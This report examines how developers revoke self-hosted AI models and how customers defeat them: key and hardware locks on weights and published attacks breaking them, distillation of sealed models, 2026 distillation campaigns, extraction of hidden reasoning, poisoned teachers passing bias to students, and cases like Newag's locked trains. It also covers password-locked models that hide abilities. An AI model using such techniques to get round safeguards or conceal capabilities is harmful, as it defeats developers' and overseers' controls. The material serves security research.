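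*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) calls these hard locks and contrasts them with soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware. A developer can tie a model to a product family or a single device. Tying it to a single device is more useful for revocation because a copied file won't work on the customer's other machines. But a key fixed in the customer's chip, like one in a dongle, doesn't expire by itself.

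Chakraborty's team also reported that its lock withstood a fine-tuning attack, in which an attacker trains the model further, usually on a small set of examples. The team was testing its own design, and outside researchers have since overturned a similar claim about another lock.

### Passport layers and forged passports

Many image classifiers multiply each signal in a layer by a learned scale factor and then add a learned shift. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, replaced these stored numbers with passport layers, which calculate them from the layer's weights *W* and two secret arrays, *P*₁ and *P*₂:

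scale = average(*W* ∗ *P*₁), shift = average(*W* ∗ *P*₂)

The symbol ∗ denotes convolution, the same weighted sum that the layer applies to an image. The two arrays together form the passport. A wrong passport produces wrong scale factors, often with the wrong sign, and these errors carry through to the network's output.

Fan and colleagues tested a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten categories. Without a lock, the network scored 91.12%. With one, it scored 90.89% when given the correct pattern of signs, 82.83% when the pattern was partly correct, and 11.44% when it was completely wrong, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they forged passports using the original training data, accuracy reached at most 84% on one network and 70% on another. They concluded that an attacker couldn't keep the original accuracy with a forged passport.

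Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, came much closer with a tenth of the data. They replaced the passport layers with ordinary ones and trained a small added component to find scale factors that worked:

| Task | Training data the attacker had | Accuracy with the real passport | Accuracy recovered |
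|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 75.1% | 70.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 10% | 55.4% | 47.9% |

The attacker doesn't need the developer's own photos. In another test, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 similar images that the developer had not trained on and raised a locked network's accuracy to 92.17%, less than one percentage point below its accuracy with the passport. With 2,000 images, they reached 85.67%.

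They called this an ambiguity attack because a thief with a working forgery can also dispute who owns the model. For revocation, the recovered accuracy matters more than the ownership dispute. The result doesn't transfer directly to large language models, since a tenth of a language model's training data is far more than most customers could collect. But some locks on language models have needed very little data to undo.

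### Passwords in the prompt

The key can also be part of the input. A developer can train an image classifier on pictures scrambled by a secret rule, so that it classifies pictures correctly only if the user scrambles them the same way. *Identity Lock* (2025) describes fine-tuned language models that work only when the prompt contains secret wake words.

The most informative test of this idea is in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). Its purpose was to find out whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model doesn't normally show, rather than to protect anyone's property. The researchers trained models with about seven billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

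On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The researchers had less success when their examples contained many mistakes. When they had no good examples but could check the model's answers, they rewarded it for correct ones. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked poorly in maths when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

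Fine-tuning probably works so well because the password training mostly teaches a model when to use a skill and leaves the skill itself in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried locking a toy model with 18 million weights from the start of its training. Unlocking it took two to four times as many examples, but the lock still failed. They had not designed their models to resist attack, so a purpose-built lock might do better. But a licensed customer can easily collect good examples by saving the model's answers before the developer revokes it.

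*Locket* (2025) abandons secret passwords because customers can share them. It attaches small sets of extra weights, called adapters, that make a model refuse to provide features the customer hasn't paid for. This suits a hosted service, but a customer with readable copies of the model's files could run it without the adapters.

### Language models with the key in the weights

Newer designs move the key out of the prompt. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the values that pass between a language model's layers unless the user has the right key. Without the key, the model's test scores fell to nearly zero and its perplexity rose to about a million, which means it predicted the next token about as well as a random guess among a million options. Part of this drop in performance comes from a rule that cuts unauthorised requests short, and someone with the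 software could presumably remove that rule like any other license check.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* locks a finished model by changing a small number of its most sensitive weights enough to make it unusable. The key is a list of the correct values. Unlike a shuffled file, the locked file doesn't contain those values. But the other weights are intact, so an attacker has a good starting point for fine-tuning.

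*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes "tiered" models, in which only some abilities are locked. These models work normally without a key. The key rearranges about 5% of the weights, which turns the same file into a second model with extra abilities. Both arrangements have to work, so the developer must train them together from the start. The researchers found that training them together could add as little as 5% to the computing needed for the main training run.

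They built models with 180 million and 650 million weights and gave the keyed versions three kinds of private training:

| Private training | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text | Steady improvement | No improvement |
| Following instructions | Won over 85% of comparisons | Won about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | Recalled every fact | Recalled none |

El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the model that had memorised the biographies. Fine-tuning it on half of them, without the key, recovered nothing about the other half even after 100 passes through the data. An incomplete key was almost useless until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

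This is a better result than the password locks achieved, but the two tests measured different things. El Feghali and colleagues ran their extraction attacks only on the biographies. One invented person's age and job don't help anyone predict another's, so the attacks could succeed only if the hidden facts leaked from the weights. A skill is easier to replace, because an attacker who wants the model to follow instructions can train the unlocked version on ordinary public examples and ignore the key.

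The paper also acknowledges that its design has no proof of security and hasn't been tried on a large model. Private training leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves, though not where it moves them. A stronger attack might use those traces to narrow the search for the key.

### Keeping a small part of the model in a TEE

Many phones, cars and older computers have a TEE that is too small or slow to run a whole language model. Developers can split the model so that the TEE does a small but essential part of the work and an ordinary GPU does the rest.

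Early designs put the most sensitive layers in the TEE and left the others readable. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) found this approach less safe than its designers believed, because an attacker could combine the exposed layers with publicly available models to rebuild much of what the TEE was hiding.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, proposed locking the exposed weights as well. Their design shuffles the weights and keeps the correct order in the TEE, which has to help with every request. If *π* is the shuffle and *π*⁻¹ reverses it, the GPU stores the locked weights *π*⁻¹*W*. The TEE supplies the shuffled input *xπ*, and the two shuffles cancel:

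*xπ* · *π*⁻¹*W* = *xW*

This is the same method as shuffling the incoming values in the three-weight example. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a related design, CoreGuard, which aims to protect a language model's general abilities because a thief could adapt a stolen model to many other tasks.

The TEE adds random noise to the values before shuffling them and sending them to the GPU, then subtracts the noise's effect from the result. Without the noise, the customer could compare the shuffled values with the originals, which the GPU has already seen, and work out the shuffling order. Calculating the noise's effect from scratch takes as much work as the computation being offloaded to the GPU, so practical versions save time by preparing a few noise patterns in advance and mixing them differently for each request.

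*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this shortcut lets an attacker break the lock. Someone who watches enough requests can identify the reused patterns, remove them and recover the secret order. Recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion weights. It works even if the TEE itself is perfectly secure, so better hardware security wouldn't stop it.

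Other attacks start from a public model. Companies often fine-tune an openly released model on private data, which changes most of the weights only slightly. The ArrowMatch attack compared locked weights with the public originals to undo shuffling and scaling. ArrowCloak, a defense published in 2025, adds a hidden pattern to the weights before shuffling them to counter this attack.

Two papers broke ArrowCloak in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) exploited the simple structure of the hidden pattern. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* showed that the locks in seven published designs, including TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, are built from only four operations: shuffling columns of weights, rescaling them, changing a few entries and adding a simple pattern. Even when all four are used together, enough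 of each column's original direction remains visible for an attacker to match the column with the public model.

An attacker who did this and had less than 1% of the original training data could build a close substitute for the protected model. The experiments used small language and image models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. The paper also proposes a stronger lock. With it, the attacker's substitute was on average about as accurate as one built without seeing the weights. The lock's designers tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it is secure in general.

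A developer that trained its model from scratch and never released an earlier version would be less exposed to this kind of matching, but Saini and colleagues' attack works without a public model. A customer with a recent data-centre GPU can avoid the split by running a sealed model.

### What a key lock adds to encryption

A key lock can protect weights even while an ordinary GPU is using them, because the GPU can multiply by the shuffled weights and the GPU's owner sees only the locked version. A lock like the one El Feghali and colleagues designed can also restrict some abilities while leaving the rest of the model available to everyone.

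The security of encryption is much better understood than that of key-locked networks. Cryptographers can estimate how much work it would take to find a 256-bit key, and a nearly correct key is useless. Nobody has a comparable estimate for most key-locked networks. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) criticizes passports and similar methods for lacking measurable security properties. The attacker's task is also easier with a key-locked network, because a model that recovers 95% of its original accuracy may be good enough to use.

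Changing the key may also require more training if the developer trained the network around a particular key, as Chakraborty's and El Feghali's teams did. If theweights are only encrypted, the developer can re-encrypt them under a new key in minutes.

A developer could reasonably use both by encrypting a locked model for delivery. Someone who stole the decrypted file would still have to defeat the lock. The lock would slow down a careless or unskilled thief, but the developer shouldn't count on it to stop a determined one.

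### Why the customer can keep the key

A hospital that receives the key as an ordinary file can keep a copy after its license ends, just as it could with a decryption key. The key to El Feghali and colleagues' larger model is only about 13 kilobytes, and they estimate about half a megabyte for a model with 200 billion weights. The hospital could also use the key once and save the unlocked weights, so that it never needs the key again.

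Revocation therefore still needs a lease and hardware that hides the key. An advantage of a split model is that its TEE takes part in every request, so it can stop its computation as soon as the lease ends, even in the middle of a session. The software doesn't have to erase the GPU's memory, because the weights there are still locked.

As with a sealed model, the hospital has its best chance to break the lock before the lease ends, while it can still watch what the TEE sends to the GPU.

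## Can a customer copy a sealed model by training on its answers?

A customer can copy many of a sealed model's abilities without breaking its encryption, by saving the model's answers and training another model to give similar ones. This is called distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the new one as the student. Encryption can't prevent it, because the answers the customer has paid for have to leave the TEE in readable form.

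The process has four steps:

1. The customer collects a large set of prompts.
2. The sealed model answers them, and the customer saves the answers.
3. The customer throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the results of calculations.
4. The customer trains an openly available model on the rest.

During training, the student receives a prompt and the start of a saved answer, then predicts the next token. If it gives the teacher's actual token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. The error is 2.3 at a probability of 10% and 0.7 at 50%. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average error over all the saved answers.

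### The student doesn't contain the teacher's weights

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's behaviour. The student has its own weights, and it can be much smaller than the teacher or have a different design. Working out the teacher's exact weights from its answers is far harder, and researchers have recovered only a small part of a model's weights this way.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One of the small models had tens of thousands of tokens but only 1,024 internal numbers, so its scores could vary in only 1,024 independent ways. Someone who collects enough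 scores can count those ways and reconstruct the layer, apart from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

Every other layer stayed secret. A sealed model that returns only text, without scores or a way to adjust them, would give this attack even less information. A customer that wants the exact weights would do better to attack the hardware.

### How close does a student get?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into six smaller models using about 800,000 examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek generated several answers with an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. The rest covered general tasks such as writing and translation, and included some data reused from an older model.

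| Test | R1 (671 billion weights) | Student with 32 billion | Student with 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 55.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 49.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 37.6% |

The larger student had about one-twentieth as many weights as R1 and reached between 87% and 91% of its scores. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base model without a teacher, by rewarding it for correct answers over more than 10,000 training steps. That version scored 47.0% on the maths test. DeepSeek didn't add this kind of reward training to the distilled students, but expected that it could improve them substantially. A customer who added it might therefore get closer to the teacher's scores.

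These models are nearly two years old, and DeepSeek had advantages that a customer might lack, including full access to R1's reasoning. The results still show that a student model can do much of the same work as its teacher without having the teacher's weights, even if the student is far smaller.

### The campaigns of 2026

AI companies have since used distillation on a much larger scale to copy models whose developers forbid it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

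Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million more exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the American government has made similar accusations. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and estimated that they had taken billions of tokens. Some of the advisory's details look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

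Neither Anthropic nor the agencies published test scores for student models trained with and without the copied answers, so the counts are better evidence of how hard these companies tried than of how much they gained.

### Does the student match the teacher on unfamiliar tasks?

DeepSeek's results suggest that reasoning skill may spread beyond the subjects in the training data. Only 1.3% of the training examples were in the science and engineering category, yet the larger student scored 87% as high as R1 in science. The ratio was the same in programming, which had about twenty times as many examples. However, the base model already had some knowledge of science, so distillation doesn't account for all of the student's science score.

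Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also states that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student. The September publication gives no figures for either claim, so outsiders can't judge how large the effects are.

A student can also pick up the teacher's faults and make them worse. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) added a few poisoned examples to a teacher's training data so that the teacher sometimes gave biased answers. On tasks outside the training set, biased answers were 5.7 to 29.2 times as common in the students as in the teacher. Because the bias was planted deliberately, this doesn't measure how far an ordinary student drifts. But a hospital that tested its student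 only on tasks from the training set could miss a problem like this.

### What the developer can no longer see

Distillers who use a hosted service leave traces. Anthropic identified the February campaigns from IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and large numbers of very similar prompts. It could then ban the accounts.

A developer that ships a sealed model loses these defences because it can't see the prompts or answers. In NVIDIA's design, the customer also decides where answers go and what the system logs. The customer needs only one account, which it opened legally under its own name. Key-release logs don't help the developer, since they record only when and where the model started.

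NVIDIA lists threats that the design does and doesn't cover, but doesn't mention training another model on the sealed model's answers. That omission makes sense for a system meant to hide weights, but the promised "exclusive control of model weights" doesn't mean exclusive control of what the model can do.

A single server can produce answers very quickly. Asad and Grunseid measured about 5,700 output tokens per second from a model with 229 billion weights, running on eight B200 GPUs with confidential computing switched on. At a slightly lower rate of 5,000 tokens per second, one server yields

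5,000 × 86,400 = 432 million tokens per day.

DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. One server could generate that many tokens in ten days. If the customer kept only one answer in four, it would need forty days, and a larger, slower teacher model would take longer.

The Alibaba campaign was bigger, at 151 million exchanges. Anthropic didn't publish their length, but if we guess that each produced 1,000 tokens, a single server would need almost a year to match the campaign, and five servers would need about ten weeks. A customer with a few servers could therefore work, without having to hide, at a scale that took Alibaba thousands of false accounts.

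### Limiting how much the model answers

The developer could build a usage cap into the sealed software. Suppose a hospital normally uses ten million tokens a day and the developer caps it at twenty million:

| How the hospital produces the answers | Tokens per day | Time to reach 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Server at full speed | 432 million | 10 days |
| Server at full speed for 12 hours each night | 216 million | 20 days |
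| All use under the cap | 20 million | 7 months |
| Ordinary work only | 10 million | 14 months |

The cap slows distillation considerably. But the last row shows that a hospital could collect a comparable number of tokens just by saving the answers it gets in normal use for a little over a year. Those answers would be less varied than DeepSeek's, but they would match the work the hospital needs the student to do.

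A cap would also annoy honest customers who chose self-hosting for its predictable cost. A hospital could hit the limit during an epidemic, when it most needs the model. The developer could instead allow short bursts and cap the monthly total, but a distiller would get the same allowance.

A usage counter would be less disruptive. The sealed software could count tokens and include a signed total in each lease renewal request, without revealing any prompts. NVIDIA's design leaves it to the customer to collect such data, so the developer would need to require the reports in the contract. If the total were forty times higher than the hospital expected, the developer would have reason to ask why. But the developer couldn't tell from the total whether the hospital was distilling the model or summarising old patient records for a new project, and a customer who distilled slowly could stay within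 its normal range.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text is valuable for training because it shows how to reach the result. R1's maths examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, most of them reasoning. The sealed software could keep this text inside the TEE and return only the final answer or a summary.

Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, partly to make this kind of copying harder, but several companies recovered some of the hidden text anyway. One tried over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but it then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A customer with its own copy could run the same kind of search for months with no risk of a ban. The developer would have to learn about the weakness some other way, then ship a corrected version and stop releasing keys for the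 old one.

Showing customers a short summary instead of the model's full reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it also makes errors harder for honest customers to find. A doctor may want to check how the model reached a recommendation, and the summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

### Refusing or altering answers

Safeguards that refuse dangerous requests also keep a distiller from training on the answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the model's safeguards kept degrading the results. Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, both of which it considered less protected. A developer can run such safeguards inside the sealed software, but they will also refuse some legitimate security work.

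Another approach is to change the answers so that people can use them but students learn less from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the goal as two conditions. Let *S* be the accuracy of a student trained on the original answers and *S*′ its accuracy after training on altered ones. Let *T* and *T*′ be the teacher's accuracy before and after the change. The developer wants

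*S* − *S*′ > *δ* and *T* − *T*′ ≤ *ε*,

where *δ* is large and *ε* is small. For example, a change that cost students twenty percentage points and the teacher one would be a good trade for most businesses. A hospital might disagree, because the lost point consists of wrong answers about patients.

Developers can reduce this drawback by altering only the answers to suspicious requests. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a method that shifts a model's internal signals to change the style of its answers to malicious queries. Models trained on the altered answers performed worse, while the answers stayed largely correct and arrived with little added delay. But the method needs a filter to identify malicious queries. A filter inside a sealed model can't compare accounts or refer queries to an investigator, and the customer can keep rewording its prompts until they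 pass.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) instead alters the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible token. Students became much worse even though they also trained on correct reference answers. This protects against students that learn from the probabilities. A developer could instead withhold the probabilities, but honest customers would then lose a useful way to measure how certain the model is.

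Tests of these defences often assume a weaker attacker than a customer with its own server. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for comparing defences, models a naive attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers without filtering them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a test's result depends on how many requests an attacker can make and how many different prompts it has. A self-hosting customer can ask the same question hundreds of times and compare the answers. A developer should therefore want a defence tested with an almost unlimited number of requests before relying on it.

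### Watermarks that survive training

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the software slightly favours tokens from one half. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens. Another model trained on this text can pick up a weaker version of the same preference.

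Suppose 52% of a student's tokens come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in unmarked text. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, that is 5,200 instead of an expected 5,000. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the result is four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the same preference would be only about 1.3 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 10 tests.

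The developer could give each customer a different watermark key and send it with the decryption key. The software image and its fingerprint would stay the same for every customer, but the developer could trace a marked student model to one customer.

Watermarks do little harm to honest customers. *DistillGuard* describes them as allowing detection afterwards without degrading the text, so they also don't make the student any worse. The customer can weaken the mark by having another model reword the answers before training. Like a mark in leaked weights, a watermark doesn't help if the customer only uses the student privately.

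Marks that respond to a secret trigger phrase probably wouldn't transfer as well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student inherited hidden, trigger-dependent behaviour from its teacher, but the training prompts contained the trigger. A customer who doesn't know the phrase has no reason to include it, so these marks, which help trace a leaked copy of the weights, may be absent from a student.

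### Contract bans on training

Developers commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. A self-hosting contract needs more careful wording, because a hospital that builds a small private model to replace the licensed one isn't competing with the developer for customers. The contract could ban any student model that does the licensed model's work, or allow student models only until the license ends.

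A complete ban on training other models on a sealed model's answers would prevent some reasonable uses. Anthropic acknowledges that this method, called distillation, is widely used and legitimate, and that AI companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A hospital might want a small model that sorts incoming letters and passes difficult questions to the sealed model. The developer could offer to distill that small model for the hospital and ship it with a separate lease.

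A license can't sensibly require the customer to delete every answer when it ends. If the customer is a hospital, for example, some answers will be in medical records that it has to keep. The license can forbid using the answers for training, but the vendor would have trouble detecting a breach and would need a court to enforce the ban.

### What the customer still has after revocation

Revoking the sealed model stops the customer from collecting more answers, but the customer can still train a copy on the saved ones. Revocation also ends on-policy distillation, which needs the sealed model to correct the copy's own answers during training.

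The customer can train the student model after revocation, and could use the server that the revoked model had been running on. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass of a 32-billion-weight student through 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. A server that sustains 5 × 10^15 operations per second would finish in about two days.

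The finished student has readable weights and needs no lease, attestation or key to run. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight student takes up 64 gigabytes, so a single large GPU can run it. It would probably work well for a hospital's routine tasks that the saved answers covered.

The copy would be less accurate than the teacher, especially on hard problems, and would lack most of the knowledge that never came up in the answers. It wouldn't receive the developer's updates, and the hospital would have to test it for faults that the teacher didn't have. A customer that depends on the best available model would still lose something important, while one that mainly wants its discharge letters summarised might hardly notice the difference.

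If the developer revoked the model because it could help someone build a weapon, a less accurate copy trained on its answers may still be dangerous. The copy could keep some of that ability without the safeguards that made the original refuse such requests.

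## What happens when the customer refuses to be cut off?

If a customer has trained a student model on a sealed model's answers, the customer has a replacement ready when the developer revokes the original. Otherwise, the customer may try to keep the original running by refusing to cooperate.

A customer that refuses to be cut off keeps using the model without breaking any encryption or seeing the weights. This takes little skill, but it gains the customer less than extracting the weights would. The customer can't move the model to another machine, and a single crash may permanently end the customer's use of it. Until then, the customer can save more answers for distillation, or wait for somebody to publish a flaw that would let it extract the weights.

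### Which refusals defeat which mechanisms

| What the customer does | Does it defeat a remote stop command? | Does it defeat refusing the next key? | Does it defeat a lease in the sealed software? | Does it defeat inspection or removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the developer's messages | Yes | Only if the key manager is on site | No | No |
| Declines updates | Only if the command needs a newer version | No | Only if the first version had no lease | No |
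| Keeps the machine on | No | Yes, until the next restart | No | No |
| Keeps staff out of the building | No | No | No | Yes |

Blocking messages defeats a stop command but not a lease, which runs out unless the developer renews it. A hostile customer would probably use all four refusals at once. Then only the lease would end a running session, and only if the first version included it and the customer couldn't slow the clock. A developer may still want a stop command, since it works within seconds for honest customers.

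### Western software in Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western software companies withdrew from customers who wanted to keep their products. OECD's *To leave or not to leave* (2022) classified 167 large multinationals by what they had announced by July 29. Twenty-five were leaving Russia entirely, 113 had suspended or reduced their operations there, and 29 were carrying on as usual. About a fifth of the technology and industrial companies had announced that they were leaving entirely.

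Bruegel's *Decoupling Russia* reports that of two business software suppliers, Oracle suspended all its operations in Russia, while SAP stopped new sales but kept servicing software it had already sold, including to the airline Aeroflot and the bank Sberbank. In October, SAP (2022) announced that it had shut its Russian data centre and would stop servicing customers by the end of the year. It would let some subscriptions run until their current term expired but would not renew them.

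Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022 but let existing subscriptions continue for more than a year. Al Majalla reports that customers learned in August 2023 that they could not renew after September 30, and that the decision may have covered only Microsoft 365, the company's office subscription. The Record's *Microsoft to freeze license extensions for Russian companies* puts the notice at two months.

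What a customer lost depended mainly on how it had bought the software:

| What the customer had | What the vendor could withdraw | What the customer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A service in the vendor's data centre | All access | Use data it had already exported |
| A subscription with an end date | The next renewal | Use the product until the term ended |
| An installed copy with no end date | Updates and support | Keep running it, with more security flaws over time |

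Losing support can still be serious for a customer in the last row. Maxim Basov, chairman of the farming company Ros Agro, said its meat-processing plants were "critically dependent" on European companies for the software that runs production. He did not yet know what the company would do if something happened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Russian industry faces code crisis as critical software pulled*.

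Many customers kept using Western software anyway. Forbes Russia estimated in 2023 that up to 90% of corporate clients still used Microsoft products, according to The Record. *No equivalent* (Tunik-Fryz, 2026) reports a survey by Naumen, a Russian IT company, in which more than 70% of Russian companies were still using foreign software almost four years after the invasion. Among respondents, 32% said no Russian equivalent existed, 16% found the alternatives too expensive, and 12% were waiting for the foreign vendors to return. Naumen surveyed only about 80 managers, and it may benefit if companies switch to Russian products.

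These figures count all users, whether they had a valid license, an old installed copy or a cracked one. Experts cited by The Record predicted that the lack of alternatives would push businesses towards pirated tools. For games, where the numbers are better, TechSpot reported that almost 70% of Russian gamers were pirating after Western companies left. Piracy was already common, though. In a 2019 survey of 2,000 Russians, 91% preferred pirated content of various kinds. TechSpot also considered the loss of Visa, Mastercard and PayPal a bigger obstacle than the publishers' departure, so some of these players may have been willing to pay but unable to.

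In March 2022, the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russian officials were discussing whether to suspend criminal and administrative liability for using pirated software from countries that supported sanctions (translated in Mitchell, 2022, *Russia to Legalize Software Piracy*). Experts told Kommersant that this could soften the effect of Microsoft, IBM and Oracle leaving for a while, but warned that customers would still lose much of the important software because the companies sold it by subscription.

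A lease would give an AI developer the same advantage. A customer's government can stop enforcing the developer's license, but it can't produce a renewal that only the developer can sign. A customer that runs plain weights needs nothing further from the developer, so its government could protect it.

### The farm machines taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol stole 27 machines from a John Deere dealer and shipped some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The machines were worth nearly $5 million in total and included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the thieves couldn't use the machines because somebody had locked them remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment names the dealer as Agrotek and says the machines' GPS last placed them in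 a Chechen village. The story comes from CNN, which relied on one unnamed source, according to DW.

If the account is right, a remote command worked even though the thieves had complete physical control of the machines. The machines were apparently still connected, since the dealer could track them. If the thieves had expected a lock, they could have disconnected the antennas before the command arrived. A customer that hosts an AI model is more likely to expect a lock, because it has read the contract and runs its own firewall.

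### The locked trains in Poland

In 2022, several Impuls passenger trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance at SPS, an independent workshop. The operator, Koleje Dolnośląskie, charged SPS penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find the fault.

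The hacker group Dragon Sector found code that disabled Newag's trains under certain conditions. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes an early version that locked a train after it had stood still for ten days. It also locked two trains that were only waiting for a place at the repair shop SPS. A later version waited 21 days and used GPS to check whether the train was near a known workshop. In one batch of trains, the location check shut them down as they passed through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, which stranded the passengers. Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told iFixit that Newag had charged about €25,000 to unlock a train.

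The researchers got most of the trains running without changing the program. Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that they edited values in the controller's settings memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A modified program would have needed a new safety certificate before the train could legally carry passengers, so they left one train with a date-based lock unfixed. That train stops working on November 21 and December 21 each year and recovers on the first of the following month. Another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, got around the location check by disconnecting the GPS receiver.

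Newag denies installing anything to cause breakdowns or to keep competitors from servicing its trains. *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is Polish rail safe?"), published by Newag, argues that the company has no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation. It also says that neither SPS nor the operator had a license for the control software, and that the researchers endangered passengers by interfering with it. Newag had earlier suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. But Woźniak reports that, in its lawsuit, Newag says the researchers installed no modified software, which makes it hard to blame them for the locks. Poland's national computer emergency team found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

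Newag has sued SPS and the researchers in two courts. It seeks 6.453 million zloty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5.1 million in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw court held its first hearing on August 28, 2024. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages. Polish antitrust and law enforcement authorities also took up the matter, according to ROLLINGSTOCK's *Newaggate*. iFixit's account, online by July 2025, mentions no ruling in either lawsuit.

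Part of the Warsaw case depends on a European Court of Justice decision that lets a lawful purchaser decompile a program to correct errors, even by disabling a function. Decompiling turns a finished program back into a form a person can read. Newag argues that changing a stored value corrected no error, so the researchers had no right to decompile. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without first studying the program.

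The train locks were technically weak, since engineers with access to the controller could read the code and edit the values it checked. A sealed model, by contrast, keeps its lease in memory that the customer can't read or edit. The trains' date lock stayed in place because the engineers obeyed the certification rules. A hospital that needs certified medical software might hesitate to modify a model for the same reason, even if its engineers knew how.

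### Why a customer may demand that no switch exists

A train operator with passengers stranded at a station has reason to distrust remote locks and hidden triggers. A hospital could lose a model through a similar mistake, or because the developer wanted a higher price at contract renewal. The Russian withdrawal shows that a company can pay every bill and still lose its software because of a war or a decision by the vendor's government. The more a customer depends on a model, the more it may want a promise that no outsider can turn the model off.

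A customer that wants protection against being cut off has the most bargaining power before signing, while it can still choose another supplier or an open-weight model. Once it has built its work around one model, switching becomes expensive. Woźniak wants public bodies to insist on source code, full documentation and a license that lets outside contractors modify the software. The equivalent for an AI model would include readable weights, which would leave the developer with only its legal rights to stop the customer from using the model.

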